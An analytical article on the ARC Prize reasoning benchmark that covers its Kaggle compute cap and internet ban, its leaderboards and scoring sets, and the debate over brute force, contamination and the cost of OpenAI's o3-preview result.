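# ARC Prize's compute cap and internet ban, and the dispute over frontier models

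## How the Kaggle track and the open leaderboard work

ARC Prize is a nonprofit that awards prize money for AI systems that can solve reasoning puzzles that are new to them. Its contest runs on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, where entries run with a fixed amount of computing and no internet connection. These limits exclude GPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on their makers' servers and are accessed through an API (a programming interface), so ARC Prize scores them on a separate leaderboard without prizes. The organisers defend the limits as a way to measure efficient generalization. The limits drew the most criticism when the contest opened in June 2024, as ARC Prize (2024) acknowledged the next day.

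### The puzzles

François Chollet, who founded ARC Prize with Mike Knoop, published the first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder tasks in the same format. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe that format in *ARC Prize 2025*. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, usually about three, in which some rule turns the input into the output. The solver must then produce the output for a new input. A grid can be as large as 30 by 30, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours.

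Here is an invented task, far easier than a real one. Zero stands for an empty cell.

```
          Pair 1     Pair 2     Pair 3     Test

Input     0 0 0      5 0 0      0 0 2      0 0 0
          0 2 0      0 0 0      0 0 0      0 5 0
          0 0 0      0 0 0      0 0 0      0 0 0

Output    0 0 0      5 0 0      2 2 2        ?
          2 2 2      5 0 0      0 0 0
          0 0 0      5 0 0      0 0 0
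```

Pairs 1 and 2 fit two possible rules. Either a 2 spreads along its row and a 5 down its column, or a mark in the centre spreads sideways and a mark in a corner spreads down. In pair 3, a 2 in a corner spreads sideways, so colour determines the direction, and the answer to the test grid is a middle column of 5s. The solver may submit two attempts for each test grid and earns credit only if one of them matches the answer in every cell.

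Each task has its own rule, so solvers should not be able to prepare for a particular one. They need only the knowledge that small children already have: that objects persist, that things can be inside or next to other things, and how to count. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger explain that ARC-AGI-2 usually combines two or more rules in one task, and that its makers removed puzzles that a brute-force search could solve. Each task in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets was still solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

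ARC-AGI-3, which opened in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small games that have no instructions. The system has to find out by playing what the controls do and what counts as winning.

### Three evaluation sets, three different scores

ARC-AGI-2 has three sets of 120 test tasks each, which differ mainly in who has seen them. Anyone can download the public set. The semi-private set is unpublished, but ARC Prize sends its tasks to outside companies whenever it tests a model through an API. The private set stays on the contest's machines and decides the final Kaggle ranking. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires companies to agree to keep no data from a test, but acknowledges that some of the semi-private set may still leak over time.

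A score on one set does not carry over to another, partly because the sets differ in exposure and difficulty. When ARC Prize first ran the same systems on public and semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks in 2024, the winning program of a 2020 contest solved 39% of the public tasks and 17% of the semi-private ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21% to 14%, and GPT-4o from 9% to 5%. In *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, ARC Prize said it did not know exactly why. It listed several possible causes, including small samples, solutions tuned to the public tasks, models that had seen the answers in training, and an easier public set. However, one entry, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, scored about the same on both sets (42% and 43%).

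The public and semi-private sets are better matched in ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize now accepts an outside result on that benchmark only if the two scores are within 3 percentage points of each other, compared with 10 points for ARC-AGI-1 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The mismatch in ARC-AGI-3 is in the opposite direction, because its public games are harder.

Even within the Kaggle contest, scores come from two different test sets. Since 2025, the standings shown during the contest have used the semi-private set, and ARC Prize reports scores on the private set once, after the contest closes. In *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues (2025) report a score of 27% for their entry. This isn't directly comparable with the 24% that won that year's contest, because their score is from the semi-private set and the winner's is from the private set.

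### The Kaggle limits, 2024 to 2026

A Kaggle entrant submits a program rather than a list of answers. Kaggle runs the program once to check that it works and again on the hidden tasks, with the internet off both times. The cap therefore limits test-time compute, the computing a system does while solving the test. Entrants train their models beforehand on their own machines, and this training can be extensive. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues generated more than 2.3 million artificial puzzles to train theirs.

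Before 2024, each entry could run for five hours on a weak graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip most AI models run on). For 2024, ARC Prize raised this to up to 12 hours on one Nvidia P100, partly because the best entry of 2023 had used all its time. In 2025, entrants got four Nvidia L4 GPUs, which ARC Prize described as double the previous year's computing power and valued at about $50 a run. Each entry had 12 hours for 240 tasks, or three minutes a task using all four chips.

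ARC Prize has attached the $50 figure to two different numbers of tasks. In July 2026, its *Leaderboard* page still described $50 as the budget for 120 evaluation tasks, or about 42 cents each. But a run covers both the semi-private and private sets, which Lemes de Oliveira's team and Case and Danger both put at 240 tasks in total. That works out to about 21 cents a task, which agrees with the $0.20 that Chollet and colleagues report for the 2025 winner. Each score is based on 120 of those tasks. ARC Prize has since removed the dollar figure from the page, where its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* text now refers only to strict compute constraints.

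ARC Prize gave a third number on its 2025 rules page that doesn't match either count. It tied the Grand Prize to an efficiency of roughly $2.50 a task, which would put a full run at $600. This may be a mistake, but it is unlikely to have mattered, since an entrant would have run out of machine time long before spending that much.

A budget of twenty-one cents per task limits how many answers a program can try. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues used a model with only 200 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny by current standards, and had enough compute for about 180 candidate answers per task. Early on, they found that their program was attempting only half of the hidden tasks. Attempting all of them raised their score from 7% to 12%, but they had to rewrite much of the code to make it fast enough. Trelis reports a similar limit in *Solving ARC Prize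 Tasks by Writing Python Code*. Its model, with 4 billion parameters, could not produce the hundreds or thousands of samples per task at which refining earlier attempts starts to help. Greenblatt's GPT-4o method, by comparison, generated around 5,000 candidate programs for each task.

In 2026 the contest split into two tracks with different hardware. ARC Prize lets ARC-AGI-3 entrants choose two Nvidia T4s, one P100, a much stronger RTX 6000, or no GPU, and it reserves the RTX 6000 machines for that track. The hardware for ARC-AGI-2 is less clear, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* rules gave no figures and promised to announce the limits at launch. Case and Danger were able to run the 2025 winner's system alongside their own program within the time allowed, which suggests that the machines were not much weaker than the previous year's four L4s, though this is an inference from only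 one entry.

### What an entrant must do to win

The internet ban rules out API models, but entrants may use open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download and run offline. ARC Prize named Meta's Llama 3 as an example in 2024. In 2026 it published a template, *GPT OSS on Kaggle*, for running OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on the RTX 6000 machines. ARC Prize warns that the model is slow there and that entrants should use it only for the decisions that need it. After the June deadline, ARC Prize announced that a small open-source language model that plays the games by writing Python code had won the first interim prize of the ARC-AGI-3 track.

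Winners must also release their own code under a licence that effectively puts it in the public domain, such as CC0 or MIT-0. Anything they borrow must at least have an open-source licence that permits sharing. Since 2025, winners have had to publish before learning their official private score, so a team cannot see its result and then decide that its method is too valuable to share. ARC Prize kept this condition for every track in 2026.

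ARC Prize has set a target of 85% on its grid puzzles since it began. The organisers first presented that number as average human performance on the public evaluation set, but withdrew the claim within a day or so and conceded that the threshold was somewhat arbitrary. In 2025, up to five teams that reached 85% on the private set would have shared a Grand Prize of $700,000, but no team reached it. In 2026, the same score on ARC-AGI-2 was worth a bonus of $150,000, while the track's Grand Prize of $275,000 went to the best write-up of a solution. The $700,000 prize moved to ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* rules require a score of 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and split the bonus, and that nobody won the $700,000.

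### The open leaderboard

The other track started in June 2024 under the name ARC-AGI-Pub. Entrants could use the internet and any commercial model, and ARC Prize limited their spending to $10,000 per run instead of limiting their hardware. There was no prize, but ARC Prize set aside $150,000 for refunds. It would refund up to $2,500 of the API bill for checking an entry that beat the previous best score by at least one percentage point. Entrants paid any amount above $2,500 themselves, which was meant to encourage economical code.

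Jeremy Berman, who held the record for a time, describes the terms in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* as 12 hours on a Kaggle notebook and $10,000 of API calls for 500 tasks, or $20 a task. (He writes that 400 of the tasks were hidden and 100 were public, but he must have swapped the numbers, since the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 had 400 tasks.) A semi-private run on ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks, so the same $10,000 limit allows about $83 a task, or 400 times what a Kaggle entrant had in 2025.

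ARC-AGI-Pub has since become ARC Prize Verified. In 2024 the headline score came from the public set, with the semi-private set as a check, but now it comes from the semi-private set. The board also used to depend on outside submissions, whereas today ARC Prize mostly picks commercial models and tests them itself, each in a single run and at retail prices. It asks that a company's API bring in more than $10 million a month. Everyone else can post results on a Community Leaderboard, which ARC Prize does not normally verify, though it may promote an exceptional open-source entry to the main board.

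Most of the old terms still apply to such entries. The program must still start from a Kaggle notebook and finish within 12 hours, but it may call commercial APIs and use rented computers elsewhere. The refund is still at most $2,500. The entrant must publish the solution's full code, but the model it calls may remain closed if anyone can buy access to it.

When ARC Prize runs a test with internet allowed, the connection is there to reach the model. On the grid puzzles, the model receives a task and returns a grid. It has no web search, which could leak the hidden tasks, and by default no tools for running code. ARC-AGI-3 needs a harness, which is additional software that passes on the model's moves and keeps its notes. ARC Prize reports ARC-AGI-3 results with a standard harness, which is the same for every company, and separately with one that uses the company's own features for managing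 a model's memory.

The written policy still sets a $10,000 ceiling without an exception, and the leaderboard still carries a note that it shows only systems that cost less than that to run. But in September 2026 ARC Prize published twelve semi-private runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 that all exceeded the limit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists costs from $17,332 to $49,791 per run. The organisers presented two of the runs as the best scores to date and referred readers to the leaderboard. The policy itself links to the Astra results, so the ceiling cannot just be wording left over from before the test. Outsiders who want a score verified still have to stay under $10,000, but the limit no longer seems to apply to the frontier models that ARC Prize chooses to test itself.

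## The case for the limits and the case against them

ARC Prize defends its compute cap with a theory of intelligence and its internet ban as a way to protect the hidden tasks, so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

### Intelligence as efficiency

The theory comes from Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy it. They can write their own knowledge of the task into a program, or train it on as much data as they like, and a high score then reflects their effort. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. Each task contributes roughly this amount:

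```
  skill × generalization difficulty
  ---------------------------------
         priors + experience
```

The full formula averages this over many tasks, giving more weight to those that matter more. Priors, experience and generalization difficulty are measured in the same unit, which is based on the shortest computer program that solves the task. Priors are the fraction of that program the system contains before it starts learning. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is the fraction of the program that someone would still have to write, starting from the untrained system and the shortest program that gets the practice examples right.

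A system with the whole solution built in has priors of 1 and a difficulty of 0, so it gets no credit for the task however well it performs. If two systems with priors of 0.2 each reach the same skill on an equally difficult task, but one needs 0.2 of experience and the other 0.6, the first counts as twice as intelligent. Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly, so the formula is mainly a guide for designing tests. *PotARCin* (2026) explains that in a grid puzzle, the demonstration pairs are the experience and the rule is the skill.

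This formula doesn't include computing. Chollet lists computing, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that others might add, but he thought efficiency with information was more useful to pursue. When ARC Prize defended the cap in June 2024, it quoted a passage from his paper about systems that need little experience and few priors. That passage doesn't mention computing either. The organisers therefore need another argument for limiting graphics processors, and the one they give is about brute force.

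### Brute force and the need for a budget

A brute-force solver starts with a small set of grid operations, such as rotating a grid, cropping it to its largest object or extending a colour along its row. It tries every operation on the demonstration pairs, then every sequence of two, then every sequence of three, and keeps any that give the right output for every pair. In the invented puzzle from the previous section, "extend 2s along their rows" would fit the first pair but fail on the second. "Extend 2s along their rows, then 5s down their columns" would fit all three, so the solver would apply it to the test grid.

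With 100 operations, there are 10,000 sequences of two, 100 million of four and a trillion of six, so the solver can find more complicated rules if it has more machines. Chollet's formula seems to rate such a solver highly, because a short list of operations is a small prior, three pairs are little experience, and the formula does not count computation. The organisers reject that result, saying that people do not reason this way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes people as seeing a handful of possible solutions and checking them. In the organisers' view, a system that needs 100 guesses to find the answer only looks intelligent.

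It is less certain how far brute force would get, and nobody has shown it reaching 85%. The program that won the 2020 contest, icecuber, solved 20% of the private tasks this way, and the best single brute-force entry since then solved 40%. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 49% of the tasks were solved by at least one 2020 entry, but a real contestant has to choose which answers to submit.

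ARC Prize's estimates of the cost of brute force differ. In July 2024, it wrote that brute force would not be that expensive for someone with a datacenter. Two months later, it estimated that the approach would take over 100 million programs per task and called that impractical. The method is less of a threat to ARC-AGI-2, which its makers screened against brute force.

The case for a budget also applies to systems that don't search blindly, because any system that generates candidate answers and checks them will score higher with more computing. Chollet and colleagues conclude that a score can now be assigned only to an approach combined with a budget. For example, o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public tasks at 21%, but took 4.2 minutes per task compared with Claude's 0.3. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC research,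 finds systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differs more than a thousandfold.

This is a good argument for publishing the budget beside every score, but it does not settle how large the budget should be or whether there should be a cap. A chart of score against cost would address the same concern just as well, and ARC Prize publishes one for the open leaderboard.

### Leaks, contamination and published code

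ARC Prize says the internet ban reduces cheating and contamination and makes the scores more trustworthy. With internet access, a program could send the hidden tasks back to the entrant, who could solve them by hand and put the answers into the next submission. Even an honest entry built on GPT-4o would send the tasks to OpenAI's servers.

Even without an internet connection, entrants can learn a little about what works on the private tasks from each score they receive. By the end of 2024, the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 tasks. Chollet and colleagues considered this leakage a significant risk, so the final ranking now uses separate tasks.

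Contamination means that a model has met the test tasks or their answers during training. The public ARC-AGI-1 tasks are on GitHub with their solutions, and many language models train on data from GitHub. The comparison that ARC Prize ran in July 2024 may look like proof that this inflated their scores:

| System | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber (2020 winner) | 39% | 17% | 56% |
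| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 44% |
| Greenblatt's GPT-4o system | 42% | 43% | none |

However, icecuber had the largest drop, and it contains no language model that could have memorised the answers. Either the public tasks were easier or its author had tuned it to them. Easier public tasks could also explain why the language models did worse on the semi-private tasks, since they lost a smaller share of their score than icecuber did. Chance is another possible explanation for the language models' drops, because with only 100 semi-private tasks, a score of 14% can easily be off by three or four points.

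Greenblatt's result is some evidence against heavy contamination, because his system relied on GPT-4o and did no worse on tasks that GPT-4o had not seen. But its semi-private score has a margin of error of about five points, enough to hide a moderate effect. The comparison shows that public scores can mislead, which is a good reason to keep tasks hidden, but it doesn't show that the models had memorised answers.

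Better evidence came in late 2025. ARC Prize sends each grid to a model as numbers, without mentioning colours or ARC. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's own colour scheme. Chollet and colleagues infer that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, though they cannot tell how much this helped or whether Google intended it. They argue that a model can now overfit to the benchmark without seeing any hidden tasks, because the public and hidden tasks are so alike. An internet ban does not prevent this, since an open-weight model can be trained on the same public material and then run offline.

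ARC Prize requires winners to publish their code for a different reason, which is to counterbalance the secrecy of frontier companies. It promised that if someone beat the benchmark privately, the prize would continue until someone reproduced the result openly. MindsAI had the highest private score of 2024 but lost its prize because it chose not to publish its code. Everything a winner borrows must also be open source, so a winning entry couldn't use GPT-4o even if Kaggle allowed internet access and unlimited computing.

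### Greenblatt's excluded system

Greenblatt built his system in about six days, around the time the 2024 contest opened. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, describes how it worked:

1. GPT-4o received the puzzle as an image and as text, including lists of the cells that held each colour. The prompt also contained worked examples of step-by-step reasoning that Greenblatt had written by hand.
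2. The model reasoned about the rule and wrote a Python program to carry it out. It did this about 5,000 times for each puzzle.
3. The system ran every program on the demonstration pairs and picked the 12 most promising failures.
4. GPT-4o saw what those programs had actually produced and tried to correct them, in about 3,000 further attempts.
5. The programs that got every demonstration pair right then voted on the answer to submit.

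Greenblatt's system solved 50% of a sample of 100 public puzzles with three attempts per puzzle, and 48% with two. Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points. Without the correction step, the system solved 37%. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% by sampling alone would have taken 100,000 programs per puzzle with his best prompt and 1.5 million with his first.

Those figures support the organisers' case quite well, since a better method saved far more computing than anyone would want to buy. But Greenblatt found that method without a cap forcing him to look for it. He also rejects the comparison with brute force. Six thousand random Python programs would solve practically nothing, he argues, so GPT-4o's guesses must already be close to the right rule. He concludes that the model learns something from the demonstration pairs, though much less efficiently than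 a person does.

The system could not compete for the prize because it used a closed model and, by Greenblatt's estimate, over 1,000 times more compute per puzzle than earlier work.

### What the contest cannot measure

Greenblatt thought that excluding the strongest models and restricting compute so tightly made the prize worse, although he conceded that Kaggle might need such restrictions. He was interested in early warning of new abilities. A method that can do a task today at ten times the cost of human labour will probably cost far less within a few years, and a contest with a low cap will reveal the ability only after the cost has fallen.

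The contest measures what open software can do on a small budget. A year without a winner may mean that no AI can generalize well enough to solve the puzzles, or that one can but its owner is unable or unwilling to enter it. The organisers have not always distinguished between these explanations. Chollet and colleagues called the unclaimed $600,000 Grand Prize of 2024 strong evidence that a solution did not yet exist, but it was evidence only about programs that could run within Kaggle's limits and whose developers were willing to publish them. The claim remained in the January 2025 version of their report, weeks after OpenAI had announced its o3-preview result.

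The organisers reply that open-weight models may enter. The contest therefore doesn't ban language models as such, but it still excludes those that are too large for Kaggle's machines or whose makers haven't released the weights. The distinction between open and closed models doesn't come from Chollet's theory of intelligence. He wrote that his kind of test was unsuitable for AI systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes, which describes Llama 3 as well as GPT-4o.

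The theory does not determine the size of the cap. ARC Prize admitted that it did not know how much compute the puzzles required, that Kaggle imposed constraints, and that it had to "pick a starting line somewhere". It promised to raise the limits over time and has done so. Raising them makes the cap less severe but progress harder to interpret, because better hardware may account for part of any year-to-year improvement.

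The organisers point to the open leaderboard as an option for systems that cannot run offline. It offers no prize, which probably matters little to large companies, four of which published ARC-AGI scores for their own models in 2025 anyway. It matters more to someone like Greenblatt, who could expect at most a partial refund.

Scoring systems on different tasks caused confusion in 2024. Greenblatt first announced a record because his 50% on public tasks was well above the previous best of 34%, which was on private tasks. Readers pointed out that the earlier system had scored about 52% on the public tasks, and he agreed that he would not have claimed the record had he known. The problem is smaller for ARC-AGI-2, where the open leaderboard and the running Kaggle standings use the same tasks.

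The open leaderboard can also understate what a frontier model can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores to ARC Prize's harness. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but the example shows that removing the compute cap is not enough to test a model fully.

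### Training that the cap does not count

The strongest objection to the organisers' case comes from Chollet's own paper. His formula penalises priors and experience, and entrants build up both before the timed run begins. Chollet wrote that developers should not be able to get a high score by using unlimited training data, and that a good benchmark should be impossible to practise for. He chose tasks he thought would be hard to generate artificially.

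Entrants found ways to generate training puzzles. Chollet and colleagues describe one program that produces endless new examples of the 400 public training tasks, and a separate collection of 400,000 ARC-like puzzles. The 2025 winner, NVARC, relied heavily on artificial puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related worry that the benchmark as a whole may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Training on hundreds of thousands of such puzzles would make that problem worse.

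A few systems show how well a program can score when nearly all its learning counts toward the compute cap. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues describe, has only 76,000 parameters, starts from random values on each puzzle and learns from that puzzle alone. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, reports training a small model from scratch on ARC's own puzzles in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 24% for NVARC. The scores come from different task sets, so the comparison is rough, but they suggest that much of NVARC's winning score depended on preparation that doesn't count toward the cap.

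The cap can disadvantage systems that need very little data. CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer card, while the 2025 limits allowed 12 minutes of one chip's time per puzzle, so it would have run out of time unless several puzzles could share a chip. The organisers do reward such work through paper prizes that do not depend on the score, and CompressARC won third place in 2025.

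### Where the two sides part

One disagreement is over whether running cost measures efficiency. Cost does rise with the number of guesses a system makes, and the organisers worry about brute force because it relies on many guesses. But cost also depends on chip prices and on what a company charges, and a program does not become more intelligent when its hardware gets cheaper. ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency more directly, because Chollet and colleagues designed its scoring to compare how many actions people and AI systems need. Those actions are close to what Chollet means by experience. A system that gets through a game by trial and error loses points whatever its computing costs, so a compute cap is harder to justify there as a way to reward efficiency.

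The two sides also disagree about what a score without a cap would prove. Greenblatt thinks an expensive success shows that the ability exists, and that lowering the price is an engineering problem. The organisers think it may show only that someone paid for enough search. Their position has shifted somewhat, at least on the grid puzzles. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that engineering was now the main obstacle to reaching 85% accuracy, but that doing so efficiently still required new science. If they are right, a high score without a cap is no longer the interesting result on those puzzles. This is a better defence of the cap than anything they offered in 2024, but it also means conceding that the contest's limits had kept scores below what existing methods could reach.

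Finally, it matters whether the exclusion is temporary. ARC Prize predicted in 2024 that breakthroughs on the open leaderboard would quickly carry over to the Kaggle contest, and Greenblatt expected the cost of his approach to fall. Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four offline entries passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, which suggests that a low budget only delays a high score. Cheaper computing does not remove the internet ban, however. As long as the private tasks have to stay private, a model that runs only on its maker's servers cannot attempt them.

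## What o3's high-compute result showed

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3, and ARC Prize presented the model's ARC-AGI-1 scores at the same event. OpenAI had not yet released the model, and the version ARC Prize tested is now known as o3-preview. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by Chollet, describes two runs. The model made six attempts (called samples) at each task in the cheaper run and 1,024 in the more expensive one.

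| | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the 100 semi-private tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens used on those tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Minutes per task | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Score on the 400 public tasks | 82.8% | 91.5% |

A token is a short piece of text, averaging about three quarters of a word. The high-compute run used about 172 times as much compute as the other run, by ARC Prize's estimate. Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra compute went to more attempts, not longer ones. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell takes the attempts to be independent and the submitted answer to be the most common one.

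The additional attempts raised the semi-private score by 11.8 percentage points, roughly halving the number of failures. The gain averaged about 1.6 points per doubling of attempts, compared with about 3 for Greenblatt's system, although gains tend to shrink as a score approaches 100%.

### Why 87.5% won nothing

o3-preview's result did not qualify for the 2024 Grand Prize, which required 85% on the private set. The model was tested on the semi-private set, and the contest had already ended. To enter a later contest, OpenAI would have had to hand over the model to run offline on Kaggle's machines and publish its code. Even then, o3-preview could not have finished on Kaggle's hardware, since it needed almost 14 minutes per task on OpenAI's own servers.

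The cheaper run took first place on the open leaderboard, which carried no prizes, because ARC Prize put its cost at less than the $10,000 limit. The expensive run was far over that limit.

### Three prices for the same tokens

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so the model never had a retail price. Every published cost is therefore the number of tokens multiplied by the price of some other model. ARC Prize has used three:

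| Price used | Per million tokens | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | $60 | $2,010 | $342,000 |
| o1-pro (March 2025) | $600 | $20,100 | $3,420,000 |
| o3-pro (December 2025) | $80 | $2,680 | $456,000 |

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, a critique by Pfister and Jud (2025), preserves the original figure of $2,012 for the cheaper run, which works out to $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize did not at first publish a cost for the expensive run. A note recorded by Willison (2024) in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* gave only the ratio between the two runs, 172. Multiplying $2,012 by 172 gives the $346,000 that Pfister and Jud report.

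In March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) began estimating o3's cost from the price of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model, and listed the cheaper run at $200 per task. According to a TechCrunch report reprinted by BusinessGhana, the estimate for the expensive run rose from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per task. The report quotes Mike Knoop, who thought o1-pro was a closer match because of how much test-time compute o3 used, but called the price a proxy. Two posts from that spring are consistent with the figure of $600 per million output tokens for o1-pro. Willison (2025) put o1-pro at 15 times the price of the released o3, and another Willison post gave o3's launch price as $40 per million output tokens.

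At $200 per task, 100 tasks cost $20,000, or twice the ceiling. ARC Prize still kept the cheaper run on its chart and in April described it as having been eligible. Switching to o3-pro's price in December 2025 brought the run back under the limit. It qualifies at any price below about $299 per million tokens, so its first place depended on a guess about what OpenAI would charge. The expensive run would have needed a price below $1.75.

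ARC Prize's current table lists $66,772 for the cheaper run on the public tasks, which does not fit the other figures. That is ten times the $6,677 that Willison recorded in 2024, so it is probably left over from the o1-pro price. At $80 per million, the run's 111 million tokens would cost $8,880.

### Was it brute force?

Chollet called the result a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks and denied that it came from brute force alone, arguing that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to the same score. In his account, an ordinary language model stores millions of small programs learned from human writing and answers a prompt by retrieving the one that fits. This fails on ARC tasks because no stored program fits, so the model has to combine several into a new one. He thinks o3 does this by writing out possible series of steps in words, judging which look promising and backtracking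 when one fails.

He also said that o3 was not a general intelligence. It still failed some very easy tasks, and it could not solve about 9% of the public ones even with 1,024 attempts. The organisers still interpret the result this way. Their benchmark paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes o1 and o3 as the first systems based on a language model to show signs of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

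Chollet was speculating about how o3 works, since OpenAI had disclosed very little. Mitchell quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who thinks o1 and o3 may each be a single language model writing out its reasoning, with no separate search.

Pfister and Jud start from Chollet's description but reach the opposite conclusion, that o3's score reflects knowledge and computing power rather than intelligence. They work at Lab42, the Swiss institute that ran the ARC contests of 2022 and 2023. They argue that o3 succeeded by trying huge numbers of combinations of basic operations, which works on ARC only because the demonstration pairs show whether a combination is right. Most problems outside the benchmark offer no such check, as when someone presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine and finds out only after the drink is spoiled.

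Pfister and Jud's argument works better as a criticism of the benchmark than as an account of o3. They have no direct evidence that o3 tries out predefined operations, and Chollet describes it differently. He says that o3's programs are instructions in words, which the model cannot run on the demonstration pairs the way Greenblatt's system ran its Python code. Their argument also fits the expensive run better than the cheaper one. Six attempts per task were enough to solve three quarters of the tasks, and the other 1,018 added only 12 points. o3 can consider many ideas in an attempt of 56,000 tokens, so six attempts may involve far more than six guesses, but that is still far from a blind search through billions of combinations.

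Mitchell had also used the term "brute-force" but replaced it with "heuristic search", which she decided was more accurate because a trained model guides the attempts. She still thought so much computing went against the spirit of the benchmark, and asked for stricter cost limits or separate categories for different budgets. She mainly wanted to know whether o3 could also solve variations on the tasks it got right, which the score does not measure.

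In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord points out that the chart of scores against cost gives every tenfold increase in cost the same width, which makes expensive gains look steady. He writes that costs that multiply with each equal gain are typical of brute force, though they do not prove it. His main complaint is that nobody had published results for o1 and o3 at the same cost. Even the cheaper o3 run used more than ten times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1, so the chart could not show how much of the gain came from a better model. Ord thought o3 probably was better for the money, but that the evidence was weak.

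After ARC Prize raised its estimate of o3's cost tenfold, Ord (2025) found that o3 was barely above the trend set by o1. That finding relied on the o1-pro price, which ARC Prize no longer uses. At $80 per million tokens, o3's results move most of the way back to their positions on the first chart, and Ord's earlier, milder assessment applies again.

Part of o3's jump in score may reflect an ability to handle larger grids more than better reasoning. Mikel Bober-Irizar sorted the public tasks by size and found that earlier language models did well on small ones but struggled once a task's demonstration grids contained more than about 512 cells in total. For o3 the limit was closer to 4,096. Most tasks have around 1,000 cells, so a model that learns to handle grids of that size can suddenly solve most of the benchmark. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, he reports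 doubling every row and column in 39 tasks that o1-mini could solve. The rules stayed the same, but o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged versions, whereas people's success rates do not depend on grid size. He could not run this test on o3 because he lacked access to it, but his results suggest that ARC-AGI-1 understated what earlier models could do and exaggerated o3's lead over them.

### Does the price matter?

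Many people told Ord that the cost was not a problem because it would soon fall. Chollet also expected it to fall. He noted that a person would solve a task for about $5, while o3's cheaper run cost roughly $20 per task at the initial price. He advised readers to plan for AI to become competitive fairly soon.

Ord agreed that costs would fall but expected it to take years. He estimated that the cost of a given result drops about fourfold each year, or about 1,000-fold in five years. That was roughly the gap between the expensive run's $3,000 per task and the $3 a person would charge. On this view, o3 showed what would be affordable around 2030, and it was a mistake to treat the jump from o1 as three months of progress. His argument is about the pace of progress, so someone who wants early warning of new abilities can accept it and still consider the 87.5% score important.

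In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of the released o3 by 80%, to $8 per million output tokens. At that rate, the high-compute run would have cost $456 per task, still about 90 times Chollet's figure for a person.

### Training on ARC's own puzzles

ARC Prize labelled the model "tuned" because OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of 400 tasks. ARC Prize later wrote that OpenAI had trained it on 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which would be more serious because the dataset includes the evaluation tasks. But ARC Prize's original note and Mitchell both specify the training set. In response to the criticism, OpenAI staff said that these puzzles were a tiny part of o3's training data and that OpenAI had not fine-tuned the final model for ARC.

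The rules allow such training. Chollet and colleagues say the training tasks are meant to expose solvers to the basic concepts they will need, and ARC Prize compares the tasks to the symbols a pupil learns before algebra. Kaggle entrants trained on the same tasks and often on many more, so o3-preview had no unfair advantage over them.

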